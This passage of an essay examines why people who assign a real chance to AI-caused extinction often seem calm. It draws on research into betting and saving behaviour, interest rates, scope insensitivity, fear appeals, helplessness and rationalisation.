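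Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of at least about 19% a year. Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that people who took such a pessimistic view seriously obviously would.

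This is a reasonable challenge to people who are nearly certain that the end is close, but a weak one to someone who puts the chance at 10%. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years justifies paying only about one percentage point more in interest on a loan, and a 50% chance about seven points more. The latter might persuade someone to take out a larger mortgage, but not to run up credit card debt at 20% interest. Even someone who puts the chance at 90% may not care much for luxuries, or may want to keep their finances in order so that they can work on preventing the disaster.

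Bets about what AI will do before any catastrophe are easier to settle. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to gain if the chance is above 20%. Someone who accepted a high probability only for the sake of discussion would probably not stake $25,000 on it, as two of the bettors did. But a person can expect explosive growth without fearing extinction, so the bet tests a different belief.

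### Saving for retirement

The simplest answer to the Irish Times' question about pensions is that a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival, and people who survive will need the money.

Consider a worker who earns $80,000 a year and would save 15% of it if there were no risk from AI. Assume, as economists often do, that an extra dollar matters less the more you have. The worker chooses the share of income to save, *a*, that gives the highest value of:

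ln(1 − a) + s × b × ln(a)

The first term is the benefit of spending now, and the second is the benefit of having savings later. Here *s* is the chance that humanity survives until the worker retires, and *b* is the weight the worker gives to retirement. The best choice is a = sb / (1 + sb). Since the worker saves 15% when survival is certain, *b* must be about 0.176. We can then lower *s* to see what happens:

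| Chance of extinction before retirement | Share of income saved | Amount saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | $12,000 |
| 10% | 13.7% | about $11,000 |
| 50% | 8.1% | about $6,500 |
| 90% | 1.7% | about $1,400 |

A worker who fully believed in a 10% risk would save about $1,000 less a year. Nobody else would notice, and an employer's matching contributions could easily outweigh the difference. Saving would be a much better test of belief for someone who put the risk at 90%, because they would have to explain why they were still saving 15% of their income.

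Other beliefs about AI complicate the test. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has less reason to save, while someone who expects to lose their job has more. In a model by Maresca (2025), households that expect transformative AI accept lower returns on their investments because accumulating wealth has strategic value. A researcher could therefore believe in a serious risk of extinction and sensibly save more than before.

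Surveys can detect differences that are too small to notice in one person. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 this had fallen to 29%. Using telephone surveys from 1990, Russett and Slemrod (1992) found in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* that people who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be savers, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people were acting on a fear that they rarely volunteered to pollsters.

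People also change their plans when they learn something about their own life expectancy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) review several studies of this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The news in these cases was personal and greatly changed people's prospects, so we should expect a general forecast of a 10% risk to have a smaller effect.

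### What interest rates can reveal

Chow and colleagues used this evidence to argue that bond markets should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform or end the world. If investors expect extinction, they have less reason to lend money that a borrower will repay in 30 years. If they expect explosive growth, they expect to be much richer later and would rather spend now. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The simplest version of the theory is:

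r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. *ρ* measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, the real rate is 2% when growth is 1% and 31% when growth is 30%. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

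Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They noted that the United Kingdom had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and concluded that markets did not expect a high probability of either outcome for at least the next 30 to 50 years.

This is evidence about investors in general, most of whom have never stated a p(doom), so it can't show that the people who have stated one don't mean it. Interest rates are also too noisy to reveal a risk of 10%. If every investor believed in a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year real rate would in theory rise by about one percentage point. But according to the same post, the American ten-year rate had just risen from below −1% to 1.6% in less than a year. It rose mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

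Later evidence doesn't fit the simple theory well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields *fell*, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer.

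In the standard model, this would mean that investors responded to progress in AI by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance). If the smaller chance explained the whole change, the 30 releases together would have lowered investors' estimate of it by 2.93 percentage points a year. Investors would have had to put the chance at nearly 3% a year before ChatGPT came out, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also reject this as the sole explanation, because the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed relative to each other.

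Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations. For example, the profits from AI might go to wealthy people who save most of them, or good news about AI might make US government debt look safer. They report that Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The theoretical prediction is now in doubt too. Maresca's 2025 model implied that expecting transformative AI would push interest rates up. In a later model by the same economist, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Investors seem to respond to news about AI, but we can't tell from bond yields whether they are afraid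 of it.

### Whose calm this explains

Many people who gave an estimate only because someone asked for one, as some respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues seem to have done, are probably calm because they only weakly believe it. The same may be true of people in the Harvard audience who meant their new estimates but hadn't yet thought about what followed from them.

The explanation is much less convincing for people who have made sacrifices to act on the danger. Carlsmith worked seriously on AI risk even though he wasn't convinced at a gut level. Hinton gave his 10% estimate without visible distress, but he has been warning the public for three years. Both act as if they believe what they say, whatever they feel.

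The hardest case to judge is a cheerful researcher who puts the risk at 10% or 15%, saves normally and works on making AI more capable. Saving and betting don't show whether the researcher believes the number, because someone who fully believed it would do almost the same. The choice of job is better evidence, since it may affect the danger itself, but it could have other explanations. Musk, for example, says he carries on because nobody can stop AI, and he could think that while fully believing his own forecast.

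## Why feeling does not grow with the size of a danger

A person can fully believe that AI might kill everyone and still feel little about it, because feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people who might die. People react with strong fear or sympathy to what they can picture, what is close to them, or what happens to someone they could name. A forecast of eight billion deaths has none of these qualities. That may be why Carlsmith's feelings lagged behind his beliefs.

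If this is right, sincere people will often look calm, and their calm is weak evidence against them.

The German philosopher Günther Anders gave an early version of the idea in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956). He thought that people could now make far more than they could imagine, and imagine more than they could feel. He called this the "Promethean gap," after the Titan who stole fire for humanity. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but nobody can mourn that many, and even repenting of one killing is hard. Anders thought that some events are too big to set off any reaction, just as some sounds are too faint to hear. He later called his contemporaries "inverted utopians" because they had the opposite problem from ordinary utopians, who can't make what they imagine.

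Anders didn't think the limit was fixed. He wanted people to stretch their moral imagination through practice, and to find the courage to be afraid. He had no experiments to support this, but psychologists and economists later ran some.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known experiment on numbers came out of the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage partly by asking people how much they would pay to prevent it, a method economists call contingent valuation. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study whether the method worked. One member later wrote that Exxon did not influence the design, but that the whole team knew the findings might end up in court.

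For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to keep migratory waterfowl out of oil ponds. They randomly varied how many birds people were told the nets would save.

| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment |
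|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The average offer came to 4 cents a bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the third. The differences between the groups' average offers were not statistically significant. Given how much the answers varied, saving a hundred times as many birds could have raised the true average offer by about $37 at most.

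The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that, however many birds such a question mentions, people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and offer an amount that matches how the picture makes them feel.

The study has weaknesses. The team discarded 29% of the answers, including those of 206 people who didn't give a number, although they report that other exclusion rules led to the same result. Critics also pointed out that the questionnaire described the birds as "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small losses.

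The economist Richard Carson, who had led Alaska's survey of the damage from the spill, argued in reply in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that insensitivity to amount was not the general rule, citing more than 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing. He accepted that surveys can produce it. Nunes and Schokkaert (2001) found insensitivity in their own survey, and found that part of what people offered was for the "warm glow" of giving. When they statistically removed that part, the rest of what people offered did depend on how much the money would protect.

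Scope insensitivity, the failure of concern to rise in proportion to the harm, is common but not universal, and it is usually partial. Even partial insensitivity can explain much of people's calm about grave dangers. If concern merely doubled each time the number of victims rose a hundredfold, eight billion deaths would cause only about 30 times as much concern as one death.

Small (2010) summarizes experiments in which people value saving a life much less when the population at risk is large. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of millions. But extinction would kill 100% of the population, so people who respond to proportions should find it as moving as any disaster could be. Sensitivity to proportions may explain why the birds left shoppers unmoved, but it can't explain why people stay calm about human extinction.

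### One child or three million

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared how people respond to one identified victim and to victims described by statistics. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Half of the letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, and included her picture. The others gave statistics, such as that more than three million children in Malawi were short of food.

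People gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that individuals move people more than statistics do, to test whether knowing this would make them more generous to the millions. The lesson mainly reduced giving to Rokia. Those who had read it gave her $1.36 and gave $1.26 in response to the statistics.

In another of their experiments, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia and $1.43 when it also gave the statistics. In a third, answering a few arithmetic questions before reading the letter reduced what people gave to Rokia but did not change what they gave in response to the statistics. If fear works like sympathy, careful thought about the scale of an AI catastrophe could leave people feeling less fear than a single story would.

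However, participants in the first experiment also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and how far they felt a moral duty to help. These ratings did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. The experiment is famous as evidence about sympathy, but it showed a difference only in donations.

In Kogut and Ritov's 2005 experiments, people read about either one sick child or a group of eight who needed an expensive drug. They reported the most distress and gave the most money when they read about a single child with a name and a picture. Giving the names and pictures of all eight children in the group made essentially no difference to donations.

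Neither result has replicated well. Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment in 2024 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications. Other researchers repeated the experiment about sick children with 1,835 Americans and found that neither the number of children nor the identifying details changed how much people would give or how distressed they felt. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more.

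The failed replications count against the claim that people feel *more* for one victim than for many. The explanation of calm about AI requires only that people don't feel much more for many victims than for one. The replication with the sick children supports this, since its participants were about as distressed by one dying child as by eight.

Another reason donations are a poor guide here is that five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are. A sensible donor might therefore give the same in both cases. This reasoning doesn't apply to distress, or to the birds, because the larger program would save more of them.

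### Felt risk and calculated risk

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people respond to a risk both by judging how likely and how bad the outcome is and by having an immediate feeling about it, such as dread. The feeling depends more on how vividly they can picture the outcome, how soon it would happen, and whether they have been through something similar than on this judgment, so the two may not match. Many people are afraid of flying, which they know to be safe, and hardly think about car accidents, which are more likely.

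In one study, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes," although the second policy covers terrorism too. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell even when heavily subsidized. People who know someone who has been through a flood are much more likely to buy it, even after accounting for how likely they think a flood is.

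Older experiments with electric shocks tested more directly whether feeling depends on probability. Participants sat through a countdown, knowing how strong the shock at the end would be and how likely they were to receive it. Their heart rate and sweating depended on the strength of the shock, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero.

This finding alone doesn't explain calm. If fear doesn't depend on probability, someone who vividly imagines extinction should be as frightened at a 1% chance as at 99%. The finding could explain why a researcher who puts the risk at 5% looks as worried, or as untroubled, as one who puts it at 50%. To explain why both are untroubled, we also have to suppose that neither clearly pictures what would happen.

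Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that people's choices ignore probability too when the outcome stirs strong feelings. Loewenstein and colleagues report one of their experiments, in which people named the most they would pay to avoid a risk:

| Risk | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

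In another experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When they were certain to get their choice, 35% preferred the kiss, compared with 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. But *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

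The shock experiment was hypothetical. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between real shocks and weighed the probabilities much as people do when they stand to lose money. So the claim about choices looks doubtful, but the claim about bodily fear is separate. The two sets of results are consistent if the odds affect people's decisions but not their pulses.

Loewenstein and colleagues thought that when feeling and judgment conflict, feeling often controls behavior. Their most striking evidence came from Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, who had people play a card game with four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but included losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not, and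 they soon returned to the risky decks after each loss. They often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win.

These patients resemble someone who knows about a danger but doesn't feel it, and carries on. But Loewenstein and colleagues cautioned that the brain damage might have caused the patients' bad choices in some way other than by dulling their fear. They also noted that the fearless patients would have come out ahead if the risky decks had paid more on average.

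*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing something by feeling, which takes little account of quantity, from valuing it by calculation, which takes quantity into account. A person can use either method. Carlsmith worked on AI risk before his gut was convinced, so he was presumably relying on calculation. Someone who relies on feeling could sincerely give the same p(doom) and do nothing about it.

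### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

People may also fail to see how much worse extinction would be than other disasters. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that only the war that kills everyone would end everything humanity might still become.

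Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to members of the public, with a catastrophe that kills 80% in place of 99%. Only about 23% thought that the step from 80% to everyone was the greater one. The share rose when the researchers changed the question for other participants:

- About 44% chose that step when the victims were zebras.
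- About 47% did when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- About 50% did when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences.
- About 77% did when humanity would otherwise go on to a very good future.

The result about children suggests that violent deaths are so easy to picture that they distract people from the future. When nobody dies in the catastrophe, more people notice the loss of that future.

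But most of those who gave the common answer were taking numbers into account. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. If only people alive today count, the first step is four times as bad. These participants either disagreed with Parfit about whether to count people who would have been born later or hadn't thought of them.

The study may help explain why the public doesn't put extinction in a category of its own, but it can't explain why someone would be calm about it. Even on the common view, extinction is worse than the deaths of 6.4 billion people.

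### Numbness and competing worries

While Anders wrote about feelings that cannot grow large enough, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote about feelings that shut down. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima, and many told him that they had seen people dying horribly around them and had very soon stopped feeling anything. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it had protected them, since nobody could have functioned while taking in everything they saw. He later applied the idea to people who had only lived under the threat of nuclear war, and to those who built nuclear weapons and planned for their use. He also recognized a useful kind of numbing in professionals such as surgeons, who can't operate well while fully feeling what a mistake could lead to.

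Psychologists, including Paul Slovic, have since used Lifton's phrase for the weak response to large numbers, but the two ideas are nearly opposites. People reading statistics respond weakly because they have too little to feel. The survivors went numb because they had too much to feel, since the danger was right in front of them and some of the victims were their own families.

A realistic account of how extinction might happen could help tell the two explanations apart. It should frighten AI researchers who are calm because extinction is abstract to them, while those who have shut the feeling out would probably avoid the account or change the subject. Lifton's evidence of numbing is much better for the survivors than for people who have only lived under a threat. Schuman and his colleagues found that Americans in the Cold War mostly had other things on their minds. Someone who isn't thinking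 about a danger looks the same as someone who has gone numb to it.

Perhaps those other things had used up their worry. The psychologist Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry," so that as they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Early evidence came from farmers in Argentina, whose concern about the climate fell as their concern about politics rose, although the climate had not become any safer. *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an Indian Express editorial about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, takes a similar view. It says AI "just needs to get in line," since people already live with nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves and still relax in front of their screens.

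The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether people have a finite pool of worry, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. If the pool is finite, worry about climate change should have fallen. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished, and the participants considered it a bigger threat than the virus.

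Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change. People posted about it less on Twitter, for example. But those who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate. A new danger reduces the salience of an old one without reducing worry about it. This could help explain why so few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, but not why someone would show no distress when the conversation is only about extinction.

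### Why some people are alarmed anyway

Scope insensitivity predicts weak feeling about every large, abstract danger, so it does not easily explain why some people feel strongly about one. Musk looked dejected when Rogan asked him about AI, and some of the people Carlsmith met in the field were terrified or depressed. Their untroubled colleagues had heard the same arguments and had just as little experience of human extinction.

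Public feeling about a danger also varies from one period to another. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to protest against nuclear weapons, which had for decades been capable of destroying the city.

The natural reply is that some people, at some times, picture the danger more clearly. Events can make them do so. Loewenstein and Small describe how Americans gave so much blood after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that a large surplus had to be thrown away, although the need for blood hadn't increased. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a widely read book about what a nuclear war would do, might have helped cause the New York protest, since it had come out that spring. *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, can't have caused the protest, because it came 17 months later.

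But this reply can explain any case if we look for the vivid picture only after we know who was alarmed. A fair test would ask people who give the same p(doom) how clearly they can imagine the catastrophe, and measure their distress separately. If those with the clearest picture were no more distressed than the rest, vividness would not explain why some people are more distressed than others.

Caring about a subject beforehand may also matter. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, compassion weakened as the number of victims grew, but only among people who were not environmentalists. If the same is true of AI, the feelings of safety researchers, who have devoted their careers to the danger, should respond more to its size than the public's do, so their calm would be harder to explain.

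Some of the difference between alarmed and unalarmed people comes from their beliefs rather than their feelings. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun's calm fits his beliefs, but this doesn't explain why a researcher who puts the risk at 15% looks just as calm.

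The protesters in New York also had a practical goal, a factor separate from vividness and numbers. They were calling for a freeze on building nuclear weapons, which the American and Soviet governments could have agreed to. People have a reason to keep thinking about a danger if they think they can do something about it, and a reason to stop if they feel helpless.

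## When the danger is taken to be inevitable or unsolvable

People who believe that nobody can do anything about a danger have little to gain from dwelling on it. One reader of Muehlhauser's post about Musk thought this explained the missing mood of machine learning researchers. The reader guessed that they become upset when the argument first convinces them, look for something useful to do, find nothing, and then build psychological defenses and move on. If so, they may believe the danger is real and be able to picture it, and they are calm because they have given up on preventing it.

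Another reader objected that machine learning researchers, of all people, do have options, since they can stop building AI, work on making it safer, or warn others. Someone replied that people often carry on with what they enjoy or are good at, and quoted a senior researcher's remark that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." A researcher might also think that quitting would change nothing because someone else would do the work. So people who say "There is nothing I can do" may mean that nothing would help, that nothing would help enough, or that the things that would help are unappealing.

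### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Researchers have studied this process for decades, mostly by showing people frightening messages about smoking, disease and road accidents. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined several earlier theories into the extended parallel process model, which she introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She wanted to explain why such messages persuade some people and fail with others. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how a person responds:

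1. The person judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy. They ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If their efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer starts to wear sunscreen.
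4. If the threat seems greater than their efficacy, they try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny that the danger is serious, or decide that whoever warned them was being manipulative.

In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they respond to the danger or to their own fear. As the threat grows, someone with moderate efficacy can therefore take more and more precautions, then give up when the threat suddenly seems too great to deal with. Witte calls this the critical point.

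Threat and efficacy can each be high or low, which gives four cases. Witte took the example hazards in the table from research on how the public sees risks.

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | Little response (water fluoridation, saccharin) | Little response (bicycles, home swimming pools) |
| High threat | People control their fear (reactor accidents, radioactive waste) | People control the danger (aviation, construction at great heights) |

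Having a solution is not always enough to make people act on a danger. In 1988 the American authorities announced that about 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded because they assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

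After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But when pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear power stations what they wanted to know, only 11% said the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity.

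A newspaper reader who learns that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% is in much the same position. The threat could hardly be more severe, and the article probably doesn't suggest anything the reader could do about it, so Witte would expect this person to stop reading.

The model is a weaker fit for the researchers Muehlhauser described. People who control their fear by denying the danger should give a low p(doom), but these researchers gave high ones. People who control it by avoidance should change the subject, but a researcher who cheerfully discusses extinction at dinner is at most avoiding the feeling. We would have better evidence of fear control if the researcher talked freely about probabilities but became evasive when asked about his or her own children.

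Another weakness is that Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling their fear, even though the protests may control the danger by getting the reactor closed. Most research on the model is about harms that individuals can avoid on their own, by wearing sunscreen or using condoms. Only collective action could prevent extinction, and joining in can be reasonable even for someone who could do almost nothing alone.

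### Whether hopeless warnings backfire

Some messages frighten people without giving them a way to respond, and researchers disagree about whether these messages backfire or only work less well. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from a consortium of American universities, warns that they can backfire, leading people to take fewer precautions than if nobody had frightened them.

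Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested both claims by combining results from 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. They measured how far frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions or behavior in the recommended direction, compared with milder messages or none. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations when the message told people that they could act or that acting would work, and 0.21 when it didn't.

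If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message with such an assurance was more compliant than about 67% of the comparison group. Without the assurance, it was about 58%, where 50% would mean no effect. Warnings without the assurance were therefore about half as effective, but they still did some good on average.

Some individual experiments did find a backfire. In one with 22 people in each group, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high. But groups that small can easily produce extreme results by chance. In a much larger experiment by Wong and Cappella, with 555 people, the effects were −0.01 and 0.81, so the message neither helped nor backfired when efficacy was low.

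Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied a stricter standard. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they intended, and six qualified. Raising the threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and raising efficacy changed behavior only when the threat was high (by 0.71). This supports Witte's idea that people need both, although six studies are few.

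The most direct test of hopelessness is to tell people that the recommended action doesn't work well. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated experiments that did this from those that left the question open:

| What people read about the recommended action | Comparisons | Average effect of the frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
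| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| It doesn't work well | 17 | 0.23 |

Even people who read that the action was not very effective moved slightly toward taking it. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that any mention of efficacy, even a discouraging one, may prompt people to think about what they could do. They are cautious about this result because it rests on few studies. There are probably so few because researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in a useful precaution. Telling people they were capable of acting had no measurable effect beyond that of telling them the action worked, although hardly any experiments tested the two assurances separately.

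The evidence favors the weaker claim, that a frightening message achieves less when efficacy is low. Nobody has shown that low efficacy generally makes people behave worse. There is also no good evidence that people give up once fear passes some critical point. In 21 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the two worked about equally well. The Harvard audience didn't give up either, since its support for preventing extinction rose along with its estimates of doom.

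These experiments are an uncertain guide to AI because about 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed were about health. If a message doesn't mention whether an action works, people fall back on what they already know. Most smokers know somebody who has quit, but people have no comparable experience of preventing extinction. The 11 comparisons about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer, which is what we would expect if people respond less when they can't protect themselves by acting alone. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for the same category, so the difference may not be reliable.

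The experiments also provide little evidence about calm. Only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected included any measure of fear. We know that people act less when they think a response won't work, but we don't know whether they also feel less. The model is therefore better supported as an explanation of why people do nothing about a grave danger than of why they don't seem upset.

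### Passivity as the starting point

Witte's model describes people who consider their options and judge them inadequate. Research on helplessness suggests that people may be passive without having reached that conclusion.

In the 1960s the psychologists Steven Maier and Martin Seligman gave electric shocks to dogs. Some could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Later, the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks jumped, but most of the others just lay there. Maier and Seligman called this learned helplessness, because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

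*Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) reversed the original theory, which held that animals learn to be helpless. Experiments on rats' brains indicated that passivity is the automatic response to prolonged harm, and that animals have to learn that they are in control. When a rat discovers that it can stop a shock, part of its prefrontal cortex suppresses the brainstem cells that make it passive. If researchers switch off that part of the cortex, the rat becomes passive even though it can escape. Rats that have had some control are less likely to become helpless later.

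If people are similar, they would be passive about AI until they saw that something worked, even if nobody had persuaded them that AI is unstoppable. A modest success, such as a safety law that changed what one company did, might matter more to them than a good argument that success is possible.

But the analogy is loose, because the animals were suffering prolonged pain, whereas people who read about extinction are usually comfortable. Maier and Seligman's revision is better evidence against the common assumption that passive people must have tried to do something and failed than it is for any particular explanation of calm about AI.

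### Coming to like what is coming

People sometimes decide that an unwelcome prospect isn't so bad instead of avoiding it, much as someone about to be given lemons might decide that they are sweet. This is the reverse of Aesop's fable, in which a fox that can't reach some grapes tells herself that they are sour.

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people before the American presidential election of 2000 and told them different things about how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if they opposed him. In another study, 203 students rated possible changes in their tuition fees. When the change mattered to them, they thought better of an unwelcome outcome the more likely it seemed.

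Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people can react in opposite ways to a restriction depending on whether it is certain or only probable. They told 76 students that experts favored lower speed limits in cities. Compared with students who read only this, those who also read that the government would definitely introduce lower limits viewed them more favorably. Those who read that the limits would probably be introduced, but still needed a majority vote, viewed them less favorably. Both reactions came mainly from students who drove a lot.

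The second experiment, with 258 Americans, was about a ban on using cell phones while driving. People who thought a ban was certain said using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those who thought it was only very likely said it mattered more and reacted much like people who thought it was somewhat likely. None of this happened when the ban was in India.

These results conflict somewhat with those of Kay and colleagues, who found that people thought better of an outcome when it merely became more likely. One difference is that the bans would have taken away something the participants did, which gave them a reason to resist as long as they could. The speed-limit study was also small, and its evidence of resistance was statistically borderline. If the pattern is real, though, people react very differently to "AI will certainly be built" and "AI will almost certainly be built."

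People also rationalize a change more once it has arrived. Kristin Laurin's three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalized the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before.

Extinction is probably too abhorrent to rationalize. Laurin and colleagues thought that some changes might be, and gave the example of a government that decided to arrange everyone's marriage. But people can rationalize the *building* of AI, because it also promises cures and wealth. Someone who does this may still give the same p(doom) when asked, but think and talk mostly about the benefits.

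Musk's interview with The Economist's editor is a good example. He thought that pressing a button to halt AI development, if one existed, would probably be a mistake, whereas someone who only felt helpless would want to press it. He had come to prefer what he thought he couldn't prevent, or at least said so, although owning a large AI company gave him another reason to prefer it.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to want faster development. This fits the idea that people come to want what they think is inevitable, but the causation could run in the other direction, since people who want something may persuade themselves that it is bound to happen. Kay and colleagues noted this problem in older studies, where people's ratings of the likelihood and desirability of various events correlated at about 0.4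 to 0.5. To separate wishful thinking from rationalization, researchers have to change how likely an event seems, as Kay and colleagues did. For AI, they could give people evidence that an international halt is feasible and then ask again how much they want faster progress.

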